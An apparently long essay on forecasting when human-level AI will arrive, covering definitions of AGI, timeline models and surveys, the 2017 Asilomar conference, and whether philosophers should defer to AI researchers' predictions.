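# How near is human-level AI? Whether philosophers can judge, and how to plan without knowing the date

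## What does it mean to ask how near human-level AI is?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Many writers call much the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Nobody knows when it will arrive, though people have been guessing since at least 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists. The middle estimates in forecasts from 2026 range from 2027 to 2050.

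A student or a minister might also ask a philosopher when human-level AI will arrive. The philosopher can work out her own view and give a date, defer to AI researchers, or decline to name a date and plan for many possible ones. Deferring means adopting the researchers' judgment because of who they are, without assessing their reasons herself. Those who favour deference point out that researchers, unlike philosophers, build the systems. Their opponents answer that the researchers disagree too much for anyone to defer to them, and that parts of the question are philosophical. One such part is what counts as "human level", which forecasters define in very different ways.

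### Where the bar sits

To ask how near human-level AI is, we have to specify whether the machine must match an average worker or an excellent one, in every occupation or most, and at what price. In an early survey of AI scientists, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Luke Muehlhauser gave a more specific definition in a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project. His HLMI can do 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, at least as well as the median person paid to do each job. It needs no more than six months of training and costs no more than 10,000 times as much as the human.

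Each of those numbers can be changed to suit the question. Muehlhauser suggested that someone worried about jobs should ask instead about 70% of occupations, with a year of training, at the cost of a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI could ask about only a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, at the level of the 90th-percentile worker and at any cost. He also noted that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on the list, it will probably be far beyond human level at many of the others, so there may never be a system that "human-level" describes well.

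Since 2016, surveys have usually defined HLMI more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers still depend heavily on how the question is phrased. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of polls that AI Impacts has continued to update, reports that two phrasings in the 2016 survey produced median dates of at least 2056 and at least 2106.

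The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a different definition, under which AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That cost ceiling is 2,000 times lower than Muehlhauser's.

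Some writers ask about transformative AI instead of human-level AI. They mean AI capable enough to change civilisation drastically, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) prefers this concept because most plans need to produce results before such a change.

The choice of definition can shift a forecast by years. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, runs one question on the first "weakly general AI" and another on the first "general AI system". In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one, more than three years later. According to the rules quoted in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the stronger must be a single unified system that reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which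 the judges try to expose the machine. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists further requirements, including wide expertise and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions.

### Reading a timeline aloud

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. A single year usually summarizes that distribution poorly.

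Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reads it, the distribution gives a 10% chance that such AI arrives by 2027, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2030, and more than a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2050.

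The most likely single year in that distribution was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The curve climbs quickly to a peak and then trails off for decades, because AI cannot arrive in the past but can always take longer. The most likely year and the median therefore differ, and people mix them up. Kokotajlo had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and in January 2026 several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected that the reporters had compared an old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians. His median for AGI had in fact moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but he had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

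Why are these distributions so wide? A small model from the same group makes it easy to see. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assume that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. The waiting time is then

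months to arrival = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is uplift today, U is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and D is the number of months in which the excess doubles. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and that lands in the late spring of 2028.

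Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value for the present day. If we start from that value and keep every other input the same, the excess needs nearly nine doublings, so the date slips to the spring of 2030. The date moves only because the estimate of present uplift has changed, since the assumptions about the future are the same.

Other inputs weaken the forecast more. The group's earlier model relied on time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a fixed success rate. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, the organisation that measures those horizons, criticises the model because changing one parameter could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, and the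 note adds that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle it. Lifland and his co-authors have since conceded much of this, and now give most weight to uplift.

### What happens after the date

Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. How long takeoff lasts is separate from when it starts. Someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late and takeoff to last only months, or the reverse. Usage of the term varies. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy credits this sense to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but concentrates on an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already hugely consequential to AI at human level.

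Once AI can do a job, it will still take time for people to use it. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates this delay separately from the time between human-level and superhuman AI. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds that within four years of AGI some AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and even odds that within ten years AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs. He therefore expects that, in most cases, superhuman AI will exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through offices.

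Metaculus also has a takeoff question, which asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive. The median answer is about 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence around the start of 2030, some ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. This is a reason not to read the site's forecasts as one coherent picture, though it doesn't prove that the forecasters are confused, because medians do not strictly add and only 357 people answered the takeoff question, against about 1,800 for weakly general AI.

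### The forecasts in late 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave their April median forecasts for the automated coder. The table shows these beside the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | What has to exist | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Late October 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
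| Metaculus | Late October 2026 | "First general AI system", robotics included | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Not given |
| Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065, if before 2100 |
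| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given |

The rows measure different things. An automated coder is a milestone on the way to human-level AI, and a company could reach it while machines were still bad at much other work. The rows also aren't independent, since Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates.

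The panel's figures assume that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and the median year if it happens is 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which moves the even-odds year to somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. This estimate is rough, because multiplying a group's medians on two questions doesn't necessarily give its median for the two combined. The superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions, also put the chance of such agreement at 80%.

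The AI Futures forecasts have a different condition. In August, Lifland and colleagues made explicit that they now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. They also reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own numbers for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered both from the model's results, which seemed to him too confident. At the start of October, the August update was still the AI Futures Project's latest on timelines.

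In the Metaculus rows, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI lay before 23 September 2026, even though that date had passed by late October and the question was still open. Many users may not have revisited their forecasts, or some may have thought that an existing system already qualified. Either way, the September 2027 median looks a little too early.

Forecasts have recently moved mostly towards earlier dates. At the end of October 2025, the median on the harder Metaculus question, which the site credits to Anthony (2020), was June 2033. Over the following year it moved about two and a half years earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows about fifteen forecasters who use roughly comparable definitions. Several of them moved their dates later during 2025, but all who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier.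 A run of revisions in one direction does not show which way the next will go, because forecasters who could predict the next revision should already have made it.

### Who needs the date

Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in the autumn of 2026 will finish in 2031. On Kokotajlo's forecast from the start of 2026, AI will more likely than not match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before then. On the expert panel's figures, the chance of AGI is only about one in five by 2039, and smaller by 2031. The first forecast gives her a reason to look for work that produces results sooner, while on the second she can train much as people always have.

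The date also matters to a researcher choosing a problem. If human-level AI is three years away, it will probably resemble today's language models, so a researcher who studies those models closely is studying the right kind of system. If it is twenty years away, no one knows whether it will resemble them, since the transformer, the design they are based on, dates only from 2017.

For a legislator, the choice of milestone can matter as much as the year. A law on unemployment has to be ready when AI is doing people's jobs, which by Alexander's numbers could be a decade after it becomes able to do them. A law on dangerous capabilities may be needed well before AGI, since an AI system could become expert at breaking into computers while still failing at most other jobs. By Ord's reckoning, Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during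 the next and 37% later, so legislators drafting such a law can't know which administration would have to enforce it.

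## What did the experts at Asilomar disagree about in 2017?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought about 160 people to Asilomar in California to discuss the future of AI. The meeting, Beneficial AI 2017, began with a two-day workshop for researchers the institute was funding, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference. The guests listed in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, include heads of AI laboratories, economists, lawyers and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

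Several philosophers came too. Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, sat on a panel about superintelligence. Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sat on one about ethics. Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Patrick Lin attended, though the published schedule lists no talks by them. No philosopher sat on the panel that discussed when human-level AI would arrive. AI researchers discussed the date, and philosophers joined them in discussing the consequences, which is roughly how those who favour deference would divide the work, whether or not the organisers intended it.

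Lin told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that as an ethicist he was not much in touch with the technical details and was glad to hear them from the people doing the work. But he doubted that AI was a single profession. Doctors and lawyers need set training and a licence, whereas anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, and the field looked to him like several communities. Someone who hopes to defer to "AI researchers" therefore first has to decide who they are.

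The record of what people said is patchy, partly on purpose. The organisers posted only the videos and slides that speakers had approved. Scott Alexander, who attended, writes in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that conference policy discouraged guests from reporting who had said what.

### The morning panel

Two panels on Saturday 7 January addressed different questions about human-level AI. The morning session was about whether anyone would create it, and if so when and how. Ray Kurzweil (an inventor and a director of engineering at Google), Demis Hassabis (DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory) and Yann LeCun (Facebook) gave talks. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Jürgen Schmidhuber (Swiss AI Lab), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute), Anca Dragan (Berkeley), Guru Banavar (IBM) and Tom Gruber (Apple).

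The organisers put a video of this panel online, but no transcript seems to exist, and journalists mostly wrote about the afternoon, when Elon Musk was on stage. There is therefore no good written record of which of the eight panellists expected human-level AI early and which expected it late.

Some of the technical background does survive. In *Creating Human-Level AI*, a talk from the day before, Bengio (2017) listed recent breakthroughs in speech recognition, translation and the game of Go. He then explained attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, which relies almost entirely on attention. The audience had heard about a main component of today's language models, but knowing about it was not enough to predict how soon such models would arrive or how capable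 they would become.

### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a better-known story about a panel of this kind in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His main claim in the essay is that no clear signal will warn us that AGI is near. He writes that at one conference, most of the famous AI researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years.

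After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about the coming decades. One feat they named was a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Guessing gets about half of the puzzles right. The panellist said recent systems scored 50 to 60%, and felt quite confident that none would reach 80 or 90% within two years.

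The conference Yudkowsky describes fits Asilomar, but he does not name it, so the identification is unconfirmed. He mentions that Hassabis was present, and both men attended Asilomar. He also says that the Winograd forecast had a year left to run, and his essay was out by mid-October 2017, which together put the panel somewhere around the winter before. The morning panel of 7 January had the right topic and enough famous people on it. Another candidate is a workshop panel of 4 January called "Will we ever build human-level AI?", but its four members seem too few for a nodding majority and two silent dissenters.

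If the panel did meet in January 2017, the Winograd forecast was correct. A system reached about 70% within a few months, but two years after the panel, the best published results were still well short of 80%. Later in 2019, a group at the Allen Institute reported 90.1%. The answer about the dishwasher is harder to score because it isn't clear whether one careful laboratory demonstration would have counted.

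Yudkowsky took the silence as evidence that the panellists were talking about decades without a real model of progress. He reasoned that if they knew what would still be impossible after ten years of research, they should have had two-year predictions ready, since those are easier.

The panellists could object, with some justification, that their pause doesn't show much. To answer well, a panellist has to search through many possible feats for the least impressive one that still seems safely out of reach, and nobody has done that search in advance. He also has little to gain by answering, because nobody will remember if he is right, but he will look foolish if a laboratory achieves the feat next year. Yudkowsky himself jokes that, with Hassabis in the room, DeepMind might have gone and done whatever the panellists named.

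Long-range forecasts, such as those of climate scientists, don't always depend on short-range ones. Someone might expect AGI to need several new ideas, each taking decades to develop, without having a view on next year's Winograd scores. But the story does show that the panellists sounded surer about the coming decades than about the next two years, and that they had not offered any prediction that others could soon check.

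### The afternoon panel

In the afternoon Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the organisers, asked nine people what would happen if human-level AI were built. They were Bostrom, Chalmers, Hassabis, Kurzweil, Musk, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the writer Sam Harris.

The fullest account is Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think About Better-Than-Human Artificial Intelligence*. All nine experts thought superintelligence was possible. When asked whether it would happen, Bostrom said "probably", Musk joked, and the others said yes, though Harris added that some catastrophe or upheaval could prevent it. They disagreed about how long takeoff would last, with several expecting years and others only days.

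Musk was among those who talked of days, but he started from an unusual point, well above human-level AI. He imagined an AI "as smart as the smartest most inventive human", and said that within days it could be smarter than all of humanity put together. A colleague who counted from ordinary human ability could answer "years" without contradicting him.

Selman expected AI to pass human level in some areas well before others, as Muehlhauser had also argued about occupations. If Selman is right, takeoff may have no single starting moment, and nobody could compare the panel's estimates in days and years without first choosing a point to count from.

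Some of the press confused takeoff with arrival. Big Think wrote that superintelligence was only a matter of when, and that predictions ranged "from days to years", which reads like a forecast of when it would arrive. Nature World News (2017) reported that Bostrom predicted superintelligence within the next few decades, but it also placed the panel in the wrong month and credited the video to the wrong institute, so it is weak evidence for what he said on stage.

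Big Think quotes two remarks that do bear on the date. Kurzweil observed that people dismiss each advance, from chess to self-driving cars, as not really AI. He expected the same argument over AGI, and thought that by the time it ended, AGI would already have existed for a few years. Harris said that people who feel safe because AGI is 50 or 100 years off are assuming that this is long enough to learn to build it safely, and that nobody knows how long that takes.

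The nine people who agreed unanimously that superintelligence is possible were chosen by the conference's organisers. They included Bostrom, who had written a book called *Superintelligence*, and Musk and Tallinn, who were among the conference's sponsors. Alexander noticed many AI researchers at the same conference who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence, and the vote might not have been unanimous if one of them had taken Tallinn's place. The vote therefore may not support the conclusion that The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us all* (2017) drew from it, that debate now concerned only when machines would surpass us.

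The disagreement over takeoff is better evidence. If two well-informed people give incompatible answers to the same question, their knowledge of the field has not settled it. Showing this doesn't require a representative sample, though we would need one to say that most researchers expected takeoff to last years, or that only a few expected it to last days.

People also answer differently in front of their peers. Alexander, who admired the conference, wrote that it left everyone believing that everyone else valued research on AI's goals, whether or not they did. He considered this a success.

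### The principle about limits

Over lunch the guests argued about a draft list of principles for AI, which the institute later published as the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Alexander found most of them platitudes. At his table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral reasoning behind each principle and led the group to an answer that seemed, in hindsight, obviously right. He heard that people at other tables nearly came to blows. This is only one anecdote, and the philosopher was helping with ethics, not with predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

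Principle 19, "Capability Caution", comes closest to the subject of timelines. It advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on what future AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of attendees supported, so nearly all of them accepted that experts disagreed about those limits.

The principle concerns how capable AI might become, so someone could accept it whether they expect human-level AI next year or in three centuries. It is also one-sided. If experts disagree about where the limits are, that is just as good a reason not to assume that AI will surpass us.

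One could defend the asymmetry by arguing that preparing for powerful AI that never comes wastes some effort, while failing to prepare for AI that does come might be disastrous. Lin raised a problem with this kind of reasoning when Conn asked him about Principle 21, which calls for planning in proportion to a risk's expected impact. Suppose that a catastrophe would affect everyone in the world but has a 0.000001% chance of happening. The expected loss can still be huge, and Lin worried that such large stakes would "break the math". So the argument works only if powerful AI is reasonably likely, which means we still need some estimate of the odds.

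### The answers in IEEE Spectrum

In June 2017 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked technologists and thinkers when we would have computers as capable as the brain. Three of them, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and Bostrom, had spoken at Asilomar. The table gives the main answers from the magazine's article, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

| Contributor | Answer | What the answer is about |
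|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | By 2029 | Matching people wherever people are still ahead |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | "Soon" | A cheap device with a brain's raw computing power |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | A "small number of decades" is credible | Human-level AI |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 20 to 50 years | Reading and reasoning about new situations as fluently as people |
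| Martine Rothblatt, entrepreneur | This century | Not specified |
| Robin Hanson, author of a book on brain emulation | About a century with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | Computers as capable as the brain |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Well over 100 years | Machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people |

Ruchir Puri of IBM gave no date, and thought that traits such as empathy and ingenuity might elude machines for a long time.

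The answers range from 12 years to 400, partly because the contributors answered different questions. Marcus, for example, considered only reading and reasoning, while Brooks rewrote the question to include consciousness. But Brooks and Kurzweil really do disagree. In his next answer, Brooks left out consciousness and spoke only of "intelligent computers like humans", but he still said they were well over 100 years away and that Kurzweil would not live to see them.

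Schmidhuber bases his "soon" on the price of computing, which he says falls by a factor of ten every five years. Even if that trend holds, we still need to know how much computing a brain does. Bostrom suggests perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for the cortex. Schmidhuber thinks that ten billion brains together probably perform no more than 10³⁰, or 10²⁰ each. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ takes four tenfold steps, or twenty years on his trend, so their figures leave about two decades of uncertainty over the hardware alone. Bostrom adds that progress in algorithms is harder to predict than progress in hardware.

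Experience of building things doesn't explain the experts' disagreement. Kurzweil and Brooks had both spent their careers building things, but their answers were among the furthest apart, with a philosopher's in between. Kurzweil gave the earliest firm date in the collection, and the Metaculus median for a general AI system is now only about a year later than his.

Like the organisers at Asilomar, the magazine's editors chose whom to ask, and their headline suggests that they liked the contrast. We therefore can't tell from their collection whether most researchers were closer to Kurzweil or to Brooks. Finding that out required asking many researchers the same question, as Katja Grace, who was also at Asilomar, and her colleagues had done in 2016.

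## Are AI researchers good at dating human-level AI?

AI researchers know things about their field that a philosopher or a minister can't easily learn. They know which methods work outside the paper that introduced them, and they have run into the obstacles themselves. They also see results first, and they expect this advantage to grow. Of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 expected companies and governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

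In November 2026, four outside researchers from METR reported on 11 weeks they had spent at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now they all thought such AI was likely to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people inside the companies had been saying this loudly for some time, and asked why nobody had believed them.

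That is a good argument for deference, but it has limits. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Uncertainty about the present speed can move a forecast by years, as the AI Futures Project's uplift model showed, so even full access to the evidence doesn't give people a date. Outsiders also can't check these people's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

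### Two wordings of one question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016. It was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Most of them were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the paper calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The others were asked the same question about every occupation.

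Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 45 years away when the question was about all tasks, and 122 years away when it was about all occupations.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later.

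The people who answered about occupations had first been asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and about a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs reminded them how much people do at work. Or perhaps respondents took "every task" to mean something easier than its literal meaning. The researchers who ran the survey don't know what caused the gap, which has appeared in every later round.

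A smaller change of wording also mattered. Half of the respondents received a probability and named a year, while the other half received a year and named a probability. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer was 40 years when respondents were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The median chance within twenty years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

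The researchers' answers look more like guesses made on the spot than like an astronomer's date for the next solar eclipse, which would be the same however we asked for it. This is understandable, since the survey took 12 minutes and many respondents may never have worked out a view before. But anyone who wants to defer to the researchers has to choose which of their answers to use. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Among those asked to name a year, the plain medians were 40 and 90 years, while the averaged curves, which also include the people asked for probabilities, gave 45 and 122. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

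### Who disagreed with whom

Individual researchers also differed widely. On average, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Many of the first group had since moved to other continents, so the gap doesn't simply reflect where people work now.

Where researchers went to university predicted their forecasts, but their seniority and number of citations did not. If knowledge of the field were driving the forecasts, we might expect the most experienced researchers to give different answers from beginners. The two regional groups agreed much more closely about the near future, and both expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about ten years.

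More than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, but many of them must have been wrong. A researcher may therefore sincerely present her own view as the field's, which is a problem for anyone who consults only one.

Later panels have also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 question about whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. One quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%.

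### How the date has moved

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and restates the 2016 results. The latest round took place in December 2024, and its results were published in September 2026. The figures below for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio.

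| Survey | Researchers in the analysis | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

A separate survey in 2019 fits the early part of the series. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the researchers newly contacted for that survey gave even odds that AI would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060, which is a slightly easier standard.

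Researchers' forecast of when AI could do every task hardly changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on four more publication venues than the 2022 survey, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the jump. Roughly the same events seem to have surprised researchers and everyone else.

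A forecaster who had understood in 2022 where language models were heading would have had less to revise. The researchers had more opportunity than most to understand this, but their earlier dates did not reflect it. The revision can still be read in their favour, since people should change their minds when the evidence changes.

The 2023 respondents' answers also imply a third estimate. They reported how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If each area continues at the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. The survey's other two estimates were 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. That 19 and 24 are roughly similar is some reason to put less weight on the occupations estimate, but it doesn't show that either is right.

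The survey published in 2026 has two further problems. Its answers were already more than 18 months old when it appeared. Its authors also think, according to Portfolio, that it probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey gets its names. The best argument for deferring to researchers is that they see unpublished results, but the survey is most likely to miss the researchers who see the most important ones.

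### Researchers and everyone else

For some years, the standard view was that experts and non-experts give similar dates for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s and reported that those made by experts were indistinguishable from the rest. They also found that, whatever the decade, a large share of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

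Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace pointed out that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. The column they used seems to have recorded how each prediction was reached, with an appeal to expert authority as one possible answer. Both men agreed they had made an error. Writers still cite the finding, but it shouldn't count for or against researchers.

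The clustering doesn't depend on that column. A date 15 to 25 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. The two latest AI Impacts surveys, at 24 and 18 years, fall in this range, although the 2016 survey, at 45, did not. This might be a coincidence, but it is a reason to wonder how much of a forecast comes from evidence and how much from a sense of which answers sound respectable.

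Toby Walsh's survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), gives a cleaner comparison. In January and February 2017, just after the Asilomar conference, he questioned 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. He used the less demanding definition of human-level AI from Müller and Bostrom's poll, which requires a machine to be able to do most human professions rather than every task.

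| Chance that it has arrived | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

So experts did differ from the public, by more than two decades in the date they gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Walsh concluded that technical barriers might give society more time than the public feared, and that researchers should try to dampen expectations. Those conclusions follow only if the experts were closer to the truth, which his survey couldn't show.

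Later forecasts have counted against that assumption. By the end of 2024, researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2042, under a stricter standard than Walsh's. That date is far closer to the readers' 2017 forecast than to the experts'. This is still weak evidence that newspaper readers are better judges of AI. They had just read an article about a computer beating top poker players, which might have made them expect rapid progress, and the researchers may have since brought their dates forward too much. The gap between experts and the public has also reversed. Portfolio reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's recent panel, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

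### When experience produces good judgement

Psychologists have found that whether an expert deserves trust depends much on the task. In 1992 James Shanteau compared experts who judge well, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with experts who judge badly, such as stockbrokers and parole officers. Those who judge well face similar problems repeatedly and learn whether they were right, while the others more often have to predict human behaviour in changing situations with little feedback.

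Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in 2009. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions saved lives. They agreed that we can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback on them.

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets the second condition poorly, because it will first arrive only once and nobody can practise predicting it. Researchers could practise on smaller developments, but a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check, and the median respondent in the 2016 survey had been in the field for six years.

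The first condition is harder to judge. Grace and colleagues concede that AI depends on scientific breakthroughs, which are individually unpredictable. But they note that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and that AI performance in some areas also shows regular trends. Researchers might use those trends to make their predictions. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many people's predictions is usually more accurate than the prediction of one person picked at random.

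Those points are fair, but they support deference less than they seem to. If the reliable part of a forecast is a trend line, an outsider can follow the trend without the researcher's intuition. Grace and her co-authors cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Averaging cancels errors only when people err in different directions. If nearly everyone in the field underestimates the same new method, the average will underestimate it too.

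Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can have skill in one part of their job and none in another, without noticing where their skill ends. AI researchers learn within days whether an experiment has worked, so a good one may be excellent at guessing which experiment to run next. That skill does not necessarily help them forecast AI in 2045. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

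### Forecasts that have come due

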